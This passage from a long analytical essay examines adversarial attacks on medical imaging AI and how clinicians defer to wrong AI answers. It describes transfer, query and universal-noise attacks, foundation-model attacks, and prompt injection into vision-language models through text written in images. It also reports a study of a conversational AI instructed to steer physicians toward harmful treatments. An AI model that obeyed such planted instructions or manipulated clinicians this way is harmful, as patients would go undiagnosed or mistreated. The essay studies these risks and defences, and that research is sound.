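The gap overstates the harm from the wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help the correct ones gave. A wrong category on the scale also doesn't always change the patient's care.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided both problems. Their radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray carried a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label that was presented as the AI's result but chosen by the researchers. They mislabelled four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. One of the six radiologists saw through the deception, so the analysis covers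 the other five.

Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time. With the false "Normal" label, they missed them between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the result. Each figure comes from only 20 readings, but the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, which is far above 2.7%.

These four cancers resemble an attack more closely than most real AI errors do. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they did not see its answer, so real errors tend to fall on images that are hard for everyone. An attacker can make a model fail on an easy image, and Bernstein's radiologists had found these cancers easy until they were shown the wrong label.

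The same paper notes that doctors who are not radiologists depend more on AI outputs and are more vulnerable to wrong ones. This matters when an emergency physician acts on an AI result before the radiologist has read the scan.

### False reassurance and false alarms

An attack can hide disease or invent it, and the two kinds of wrong answer affect readers differently.

The most detailed recent evidence on false reassurance comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial program made by Lunit. The researchers chose the cases so that the program missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. The readers found a median of 71% of the 14 missed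 cancers when unaided, but 39% when using the program.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on those cases, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to this drop, but fixations fell by only 6% while detections fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

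When the AI raised false alarms, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgment. That may understate the risk, because the program scored each marked area from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more, and a score as low as 10 may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the healthy mammograms, which had two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with it. Adversarial noise can push a model's confidence to nearly 100%, which may not reassure readers in the same way.

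Bernstein's radiologists did follow false alarms. Reading without AI, they wanted a CT scan 51.4% of the time for the eight healthy patients. When the AI falsely labeled these patients' X-rays "Abnormal", that rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The X-rays were evidently ambiguous, like the borderline moles a careful fraudster would choose, and the label settled the doubt in most cases.

Experience seems to help more against false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, half of which included a false alarm from the commercial program mdbrain. The three least experienced were certain that no aneurysm was present in 63.3% of their readings of the falsely marked spots without the program, but in only 23.3% when they saw its mark. With the program,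 they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced were certain in 63.3% of readings with or without the mark. However, many of the nine trusted that the makers had tuned the program to miss very little and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook, which could help an attacker who wanted to hide one.

Evidence from emergency care is more favourable to the human reader. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared AI programs that look for bleeding inside the skull with radiologists who could see the AI results. The programs missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, so the radiologists must have caught at least 33 of the 45. The programs also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists raised four. The radiologists may have learned to be sceptical of the software because it flagged about one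 in eight scans without a bleed, and a more accurate program would give them less practice in disagreeing with it.

People do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, from 2026, examined readers who gave the second opinion on a mammogram after either a person or an AI had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI as if it came from a person.

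### Reading before the AI or after it

A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI result has already searched for disease, so a false result can't cut that search short and can do harm only by changing the radiologist's decision. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) had participants interpret X-ray images before seeing the AI's interpretation. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

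The 4.8-point loss is much smaller than the roughly 30-point losses that Bernstein and Taib measured, but the tasks and participants differed, so the reading order may explain only part of the improvement. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output and calls this the cheapest protection available.

Reading a scan unaided before seeing the AI's marks takes longer. Radiologists in Kim's study took 136 seconds per scan on average when they looked at the marks first, compared with 179 without AI. A hospital that bought the software to save those 43 seconds would lose most of the benefit if it required a full unaided reading first.

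### When the AI can argue

A classifier gives a score or marks a region, but newer systems can explain and defend their answers. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors resist such a system when it has been instructed to mislead them. The study gave 225 physicians from 42 countries real, anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions with help from the same AI model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards the correct option in one condition and a harmful option in the other. The physicians did not know about these instructions.

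Physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of the targeted points with the adversarial AI and at 2% with the aligned one. Their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. With the adversarial AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

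The experiment tested dialogue rather than altered scans, and the model was instructed to persuade over several exchanges. Pixel noise that changes a "pneumothorax" score to a "normal" one involves no such persuasion, so the 49% doesn't estimate what a noise attack would achieve. The finding about suspicion is more relevant, because if so few physicians recognise manipulation by a system that is actively misleading them, a radiologist is unlikely to infer an attack from one odd score.

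### The legal risk of disagreeing

Radiologists also have to consider how their decision would look in court. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment, later asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a lung abnormality in a patient who later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the figure was 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed, and 78.7% in the lung case when the AI had found the cancer.

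The AI was right in the cases that went worst for the radiologist. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm harms nobody and is unlikely to be sued. But radiologists must decide before they know whether the AI is right, and the safer course is to order another test. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. In Bernstein's X-ray experiment, radiologists followed 86.0% of the false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file and 80.5% when they believed it would not, even though they could not actually be sued.

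The pressure is therefore mainly to accept false alarms. This somewhat helps an attacker who wants to cause unnecessary treatment. It helps one who wants to hide a disease much less, because agreeing with an AI that missed the bleed lowered the radiologist's risk by only about six points.

Two changes made the participants more lenient toward the radiologist. The first was telling them how often the AI's negative results were wrong, which cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. The second was changing the order of reading, which Bernstein's team tested in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. They told 282 people that an AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had rejected the flag. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result in view,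 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI. Reading the scan alone first, which protects the diagnosis from a wrong AI answer, thus also seems to reduce the radiologist's legal risk in rejecting the AI's answer.

These are reactions to written summaries, and a jury that has heard lawyers and expert witnesses might decide differently. Bettelheim reports that few real precedents exist.

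### Where nobody reads the image

None of this protects a patient whose image no clinician opens. Regulators had permitted three such uses before 2026. The FDA authorized three autonomous programs for diabetic eye disease: IDx-DR in 2018, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it classes them as normal. In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS in England on new treatments and devices, conditionally recommended DERM for sorting suspicious moles while hospitals collect more evidence. Depending on the local set-up, a patient whose mole DERM classes as harmless may leave the urgent cancer pathway before a dermatologist has looked at the photograph.

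In all three uses, a person still reviews false alarms. When an eye program reports disease, a specialist examines the patient's eye, and a radiologist reads any X-ray that ChestLink does not class as normal. An attack that invents disease would therefore usually lead to an unnecessary appointment. A normal result ends the process, so if an attack hid disease, no clinician would check for it until the patient's next screening or first symptoms.

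The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, wants to extend AI's autonomy much further. Its model state law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI with no human supervision of individual cases. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and an AI can replace one of them. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which *Human–AI interaction* cites, this halved the number of independent human readings without reducing cancer detection, though 38% more cases went to arbitration. The remaining reader is safe from automation bias as long as the AI's opinion stays hidden, but is the only person left to catch a cancer that adversarial noise makes the AI miss. A single reader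 can also miss abnormalities. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, a retrospective Japanese study from 2026, first readers had found 59.3% of the abnormalities in a set of suspicious chest X-rays, compared with 62.5% to 77.3% for the three AI models tested.

AI can also sort images before anyone reads them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) warns that this may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold, because the high-risk pile contains more cancers than usual. The reverse may hold for the low-risk pile. If noise moved a cancer there, the radiologist reading that image would expect to find almost no cancers.

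### The same attack in different workflows

Suppose an attacker wants software to call a lung cancer normal and succeeds with 90% of images. The patient comes to harm only if the clinician then misses the cancer too, so the attacker's overall success rate is:

success = share of images that fool the AI × share of false answers that the clinician accepts

Bernstein's experiment supplies the second number, because its planted errors fell on cancers that the radiologists could otherwise see.

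| Workflow | Cancers missed when the AI output is "Normal" | Overall success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees the AI result, which stays on file | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| Radiologist sees the AI result, which is not kept | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Result stays on file, and the AI outlines suspicious areas on other images | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Nobody reads the image | 100% | 90% |

A reader who sees the false answer thus stops about two thirds of the attacks that fool the AI, which is valuable but far from complete protection. The confidence interval for the first row gives an overall success rate between 19% and 42%. The third row may overstate how much the outlines help, because that session always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times.

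Taib's mammogram experiment suggests a higher success rate of 55%, because readers missed 61% of the cancers that the program had missed. But they had missed 29% of the same cancers without AI. Counting only the extra misses, the attack would raise the miss rate by 29 percentage points for those mammograms and 27 for Bernstein's X-rays, which is close for two small experiments on different diseases. In the emergency study, which observed real practice, radiologists missed at most 12 of the 45 bleeds that the AI had missed (27%), so at most 24% of attacks would succeed if radiologists treated attacked scans the same way.

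In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, a much higher figure. It would be a poor number to use here because those readers had an AUC of only 0.69 without help and would probably have missed many of the abnormalities anyway.

An attack is also more likely to be noticed if it alters more images. If an attacker alters ten scans with visible cancers, about nine will fool the AI, and radiologists in the first workflow will overrule it on about six. Pesapane advises radiologists to write a brief note whenever they overrule the software, to learn where it fails in their own department, and these notes could also expose an attack.

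Hall reports that Paola Clauser, in an editorial on Taib's study, advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of images, because radiologists who are used to a reliable program may not notice when an update makes it worse. This safeguard would be less useful against adversarial noise, which changes the patient's image but not the program, so the program would still pass the test.

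## Whether an attacker can fool a model without access to it

The 90% success rate in that calculation is plausible for an attacker who has the model's weights. A dermatologist trying to fool an insurer's software, or an intruder in a hospital network, usually would not have them. They would have to attack without the weights, and their chance of success would depend mainly on how closely they could imitate the target model.

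### Transfer, queries and one pattern for many images

In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads a surrogate model or trains one on the kind of images the target model analyzes. The attacker then computes the perturbation on the surrogate and submits the altered image to the target.

An attack built on one model can fool another because models trained for the same task tend to divide healthy from diseased images in similar places. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that two models' decision boundaries, the points at which their answers change, were on average closer to each other than to the images. A change that moves an image across one boundary will therefore often move it across the other.

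In a query attack, the attacker experiments on the target model itself. If the model returns a probability, the attacker can make a small change to the image, see whether the probability rises or falls, and keep the changes that help. Testing each pixel of a 512 × 512 image separately would take more than 262,000 queries, so researchers look for methods that need far fewer. Some methods need only the final label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one and reports tests on live commercial services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, none of which was a medical product.

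Few people with a motive to fool a medical model can send it unlimited queries. According to Chang and colleagues, healthcare practitioners typically see both a model's input and its output, while patients generally have no direct access. Staff who use a model every day could therefore test altered images on it. A dermatologist who wants to fool an insurer's model gets only one answer per claim, and every claim carries his name. Submitting hundreds of nearly identical photographs of one mole would expose the attempt, unless the insurer used a product that he could also buy and test in private.

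Both methods normally produce a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested such patterns on classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia, using seven network architectures, and found the models vulnerable. An intruder could compute a pattern in advance and add it to every passing scan. The unconfirmed report about an English hospital trust describes an attack of this type.

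The attacker may not need medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed universal patterns from ordinary photographs. The patterns worked on medical models built from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, a common shortcut called pre-training.

### How closely the surrogate has to match

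Bortsova and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes with each wrong guess about the target. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and others started from random weights. They also split each set of medical images in two, so that they could train a surrogate on either the target's own training images or images from different patients. The attacker could not query the target or change any pixel by more than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

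The first table shows the AUC of pre-trained targets. Here every surrogate learned from the same images as its target.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same architecture, not pre-trained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
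| Different architecture, not pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.00 means every altered image of a diseased eye scored below every altered image of a healthy one. When the surrogate had not been pre-trained, the same retinal model's AUC stayed at 0.80 or higher. An attacker who wrongly assumed the target started from random weights would therefore have achieved little, but few attackers would have made that mistake because pre-training on ImageNet was so common.

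The second table leaves pre-training out altogether and varies the training images.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, separate images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many separate images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
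| Different architecture, separate images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as many separate images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the least favourable case for the attacker, the retinal model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, the chest X-ray model's from 0.75 to 0.69 and the tissue model's from 0.87 to 0.71. Even these results may overstate what an attacker could do, because the separate images came from the same public collection as the target's and were labelled and prepared in the same way. A company's private images would probably differ more. But each attack used one surrogate and a basic method, and a determined attacker could combine several surrogates.

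Pre-training did not always help the attacker. Between two tissue models with the same architecture and training images, the attack was weaker when both were pre-trained (0.61) than when neither was (0.41). Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training helped the attacker more where it also improved performance on clean images more. That improvement was 0.08 for the retina, 0.03 for chest X-rays and zero for tissue. Their explanation is that a network that gains a lot from ImageNet also keeps a lot of what it learned there, so it ends up more like other networks pre-trained the same way.

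Where that benefit is large, shared pre-training can make up for the surrogate and target being trained on different data. In a further test, the researchers trained targets on only a tenth as many images and attacked them with surrogates trained on a larger, separate set. When both models were pre-trained and had the same architecture, the retinal target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. With a different architecture, it still fell to 0.45. In the equivalent same-architecture tests, AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 for chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 for tissue. The attack barely affected small retinal models without pre-training, but their clean AUC was only 0.61, so they were of little use to begin with.

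According to Bortsova and colleagues, every previous study of black-box attacks on medical imaging had trained the target and the surrogate on the same images. That includes the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, whose surrogate also shared the target's architecture and pre-training. Its near-total success on retinal photographs agrees with the 0.00 in the first table. Both figures are for an attacker who has guessed or copied almost everything about the target, so neither is a fair estimate of what an outsider would achieve against a company that trains on private data.

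### Stronger noise is easier to see

An attacker with a poor surrogate can try to compensate with stronger noise. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on models without pre-training, using surrogates trained on the same images as the targets. These are the AUCs under the one-step FGSM attack.

| Limit per pixel (scale −1 to 1) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
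| 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

On chest X-rays, where the noise was faintly visible at 0.02, tripling it lowered the AUC by only another 0.03. On retinal and tissue images, the attack was still getting stronger when the noise became noticeable. Bortsova and colleagues concluded that the noise became visible before it became highly effective, and that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" without access to the model. Ma and colleagues had called medical models easier to attack, but they had full access to the models they attacked.

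An AUC near 0.5 would satisfy a saboteur but not a fraudster, who needs a particular answer for a particular photograph.

If the attacker changes only the copy that goes to the AI software, the change doesn't have to be invisible to clinicians, so the 0.06 row is more relevant.

### When products share a foundation model

In 2021, developers often shared a starting point, but many now share much more of the finished system because they build on the same foundation models. A foundation model is a large network trained on an enormous general collection of images. It converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and a developer adds a small classifier that turns the features into a diagnosis. Anyone can download an open foundation model, so an attacker who knows which one a product uses already has most of the target and lacks only the small classifier and any adjustments the developer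 made.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, designed an attack for this situation. It aims at the features and ignores the diagnosis. The researchers compared an image's features before the attack, a, with its features afterwards, b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The program adjusted one noise pattern to minimize the similarity across 900 small tissue images. It needed no access to the final classifier and took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card.

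The researchers made the attack pattern using one open model, UNI2-h, and it cut that model's accuracy at sorting nine types of tissue to 12%, roughly what guessing would give. They then applied the pattern unchanged to six other open models. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. So these foundation models from different organisations were similar enough for an attack on one to damage the others, even though the attacker used none of their weights.

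The noise was strong, however, with a limit probably about eight times the 0.02 that Bortsova and colleagues used. On tissue images from another collection, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20%. The pattern also spread the models' confidence over several wrong answers instead of steering them to one, which again makes it more useful for sabotage than for fraud.

All seven models that Wang and colleagues tested were free to download, and each had a simple classifier that judged one small patch at a time. They extrapolate from these results when they write that even proprietary and "potentially FDA-regulated" systems are open to such attacks. A product that reads whole slides combines the features of many patches. They expect such a product to fail too, but did not test one.

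Companies have started to use foundation models in authorised products. In January 2026, Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that looks for 14 kinds of urgent finding. Aidoc developed the underlying foundation model itself, so an attacker can't assume that any public model resembles it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the clearance of a chest X-ray program "built on a foundation model", which could be open or private. In November the FDA gave a program that drafts radiology reports its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

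If several such products used the same open model, attackers would again have a model similar to their target, which is what made the 2018 experiment so successful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any do, because most manufacturers do not disclose their techniques. None of these transfer experiments attacked an authorised product.

### Noise against models that read images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *When Background Matters* tests whether noise made on open models transfers to this newer type of model. The surrogates were four versions of CLIP, a widely used open network trained to match pictures with captions. The targets were two open general models, two medical ones, and two closed commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The attack alters only the background of the scan, not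 the diseased area.

An AI judge scored how far each answer departed from the correct findings while remaining plausible. A higher score means a more successful attack.

| Limit (grey levels out of 255) | Qwen2.5-VL (open) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | MedVLM-R1 (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The attack transfers, but mostly to open general models and mostly at 16 grey levels, about six times the limit in Bortsova's experiments. The lower scores are hard to interpret because the main comparison includes no score for unaltered images. The attack could score some points when a model simply misreads a scan, so part of the 0.33 for Gemini may be ordinary error. For GPT-5, the paper's text and table differ on how well earlier attacks did, so the claimed improvement is uncertain.

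The paper also describes the attack as working on both the image and the accompanying text. The image component alone lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.47 on Qwen and from 0.46 to 0.26 on Gemini. This image-only result matters for a fraudster who can submit a picture but can't choose the question the insurer's software pairs with it.

Visibility is also still a problem for transfer attacks. Earlier ones on vision-language models left conspicuous marks on greyscale scans, and medical interns rated one of them, FOA-Attack, 1.5 for preserving image quality. The new attack scored 3.5, which is much better but still well below the maximum if the scale ran to 5, as it did for the overall rating.

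### Instructions written into the image

Vision-language models can also read words in an image. Someone who adds a sentence telling the model to report a healthy organ may get that report, because the model can't reliably distinguish its user's request from text in the image. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike adversarial noise, it uses written instructions, so the attacker needs no gradient, surrogate model or knowledge of the network, only the ability to add text to the image. Prompt injection doesn't work on an ordinary classifier that returns a probability, because such a classifier can't follow instructions.

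Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tried 594 attacks on four general-purpose models. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. For each attack, they put an instruction in the written question, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it.

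| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In some versions, the researchers made the text tiny or nearly the same shade as its background, so that a person would be unlikely to notice it. This made little difference to how well the attack worked on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers with it, fewer than it missed in the images without any injection.

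These models date from 2024. Every patient had cancer, so the experiment could test only whether an attack could hide disease. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 clips of surgical video. Misleading text on screen throughout each clip cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 22%, so one generation of development reduced the problem but did not solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video.

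False text could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that was not there. Disguising the text often weakened the attack. On ten clips of real bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right every time without an attack, 77% of the time with plain text on screen, and 93% of the time when the text imitated the device information shown by surgical equipment. The disguise did not weaken the attack on o4-mini-high, whose accuracy fell to 50% with either version. Ten clips are too few for precise comparisons, but the trade-off between hiding an attack and making it work evidently exists for text as well as for noise.

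A doctor who reads the model's answer may have little chance of noticing an attack. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in discharge letters and medical images and gave them to Google's open model Gemma 3. When the instructions made the model leave out the patient's disease, two physicians judging the answers flagged almost none of them, because the summaries were fluent and reassuring. When hidden text in an image made the model recommend a particular blood-pressure drug, the physicians flagged 74% or 87% of the answers, depending on the type of injection. The physicians were judging the written answers, whereas a radiologist with the scan open would have better evidence of an omission.

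Hidden text is riskier than noise for an attacker who may later be investigated. Faint noise can pass for grain or poor image quality, but a written instruction to ignore a tumour has no innocent explanation.

Some medical AI systems combine several models, which might catch each other's mistakes. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coupled or Independent?* on a system that diagnoses suspicious skin from photographs. One part looks up similar pictures in a reference collection and takes their majority diagnosis. The other is a vision-language model that reasons about the image and the retrieved examples. The researchers placed a short, faint, false diagnosis on each photograph and measured how often the two parts disagreed, since a disagreement would have raised an alarm.

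The result depended on an ordinary processing step. When the software cropped the photograph to the mole before searching, the text stayed about nine pixels high in the researchers' worked example, and both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases. When it shrank the whole photograph first, the text was under three pixels high, and they did so in 35%. Both figures include any mistakes the system would have made anyway. Neutral text of the same size had no detectable effect on the search, so the meaning of the words mattered.

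The search tool in that system does not follow instructions. It uses an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, and such encoders respond to written words in an image as if they described the scene. A product can therefore be vulnerable to text in an image even if it is not a chatbot, but the text must still be legible after the image is resized for the network.

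## Who would gain, and whether cheaper fraud would do

Someone who can fool a medical model still needs a reason to do it, and will normally choose the easiest method that brings the same reward. People with a motive also differ in their access to the image. A dermatologist takes the photograph, while an outsider first has to break into a hospital's network.

### Providers who bill for each service

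Under fee-for-service payment, an insurer pays a doctor or hospital separately for each visit, test and operation, so providers who do more earn more. Upcoding means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one the provider performed. Finlayson and colleagues call the practice rampant and cite research showing that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount over 90% of the time.

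Upcoding takes a few keystrokes, and software can do it for a whole organisation. Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) describes a $45 million settlement with the US Justice Department over allegations that a provider had manipulated the algorithm in its electronic records system to encourage unnecessary care and bill the highest-paying code. If the allegations are true, the provider altered a medical algorithm for money, but it did not have to disguise any input because it controlled the program.

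The Justice Department announces its largest health fraud cases together each year. In June 2026 it charged 455 people, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, in cases involving more than $6.5 billion in allegedly false claims, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). The 2025 operation involved 324 defendants and $14.6 billion in intended losses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas' *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas* (2025). The totals vary widely because of a few huge schemes, such as one international organisation that allegedly submitted more than $10 billion of the 2025 claims. Insurers also pay only part of what fraudsters bill. For example, providers billed Medicare over $4 billion for one company's wound grafts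 and received over $2 billion.

The schemes in the 2026 announcement mostly rely on false bills and kickbacks. Defendants allegedly billed for catheters that nobody received, and for at least 500 hours of counselling a day at a company whose staff could not have worked that many hours. The company selling the wound grafts allegedly paid about 40% of the price to marketers and medical providers, who put the grafts on wounds that did not need them. One nurse practitioner in Texas allegedly billed Medicare an average of more than $1 million per patient.

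The list includes only people whom investigators caught, so it would omit any method good enough to escape notice. Still, fraudsters evidently find it worthwhile to bill very large sums using methods that investigators can expose by comparing dates and staff numbers.

One defendant allegedly tried to fool a statistical check. Investigators look at the share of a hospice's patients who leave alive, because a high share suggests that the hospice enrols people who are not dying. The defendant, a Californian hospice owner, allegedly paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 per person for the details of people who had just died. He then allegedly billed for a few days of care for each, to make his figures look normal. Like an adversarial attack, this scheme changes the input to change a detector's output, but it relies on bribery rather than gradient calculations.

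### Fraud that involves images

A fraudulent bill for a scan may involve a genuine image but misrepresent who did the work. *Maryland physician to pay $500K billing fraud settlement*, from Becker's ASC, reports that a doctor, without admitting guilt, settled allegations that she billed for ultrasound studies on days when her travel records placed her abroad. *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that a company admitted it had not ensured that American radiologists properly reviewed draft reports written by contractors in India.

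The Wisconsin dentist Scott Charmoli persuaded patients to buy crowns, broke their teeth with his drill, and sent insurers X-rays of the damage, according to *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022). He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. The X-rays were unedited and showed the right patients, so a test for tampering would have found nothing. At his trial, prosecutors could point out that he fitted more crowns than about 95% of Wisconsin dentists, which adversarial noise would not have hidden.

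The closest real case to the forgery that researchers worry about is a dispute over a dental licence in New Mexico. Michael Davis, a dentist who writes for Dentistry Today, describes a complaint alleging that another dentist sent the insurer Delta Dental an X-ray altered to show advanced decay. The dentist had also given the insurer another version, so it could compare the two. They matched exactly, including the camera angle, except that only one showed the decay. In January 2021 a federal judge refused to stop the state board from revoking the dentist's licence. Davis treats the ruling as confirmation of the forgery, but the passage he quotes only repeats the allegation.

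Insurers have done badly at spotting altered X-rays when they have no second version to compare. In a 1999 study that Davis cites from the *Journal of the American Dental Association*, researchers drew decay, fractures and other problems onto X-rays and asked insurers to authorise treatment. The insurers agreed every time. In another study he cites, dentists who looked for manipulated images identified them in 56% of cases, when guessing would have given 50%.

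### Whether insurers use AI to check images

Some dental insurers now appear to run images through a model and also check whose they are, which together would give fraudsters a reason to use adversarial noise. Delta Dental's *The intelligent future of dental insurance* explains that dentists often send X-rays with their claims and that insurers receive more than their reviewers can look at.

The software company Pearl catches reused images by computing a fingerprint of each one and comparing it with earlier claims, according to Dentistry Today's *AI Helps Dental Insurers Find Waste and Fraud in Radiographs*. Pearl told the magazine that one provider had used a single X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients, and that another had submitted one patient's X-rays 18 times. Becker's Dental's *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud* reports that Pearl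 says it has found thousands of cases of reused images. Liberty Dental Plan, an insurer that works with Pearl, estimates that 17% to 20% of its yearly claims are fraudulent, though both companies have an interest in the problem looking large.

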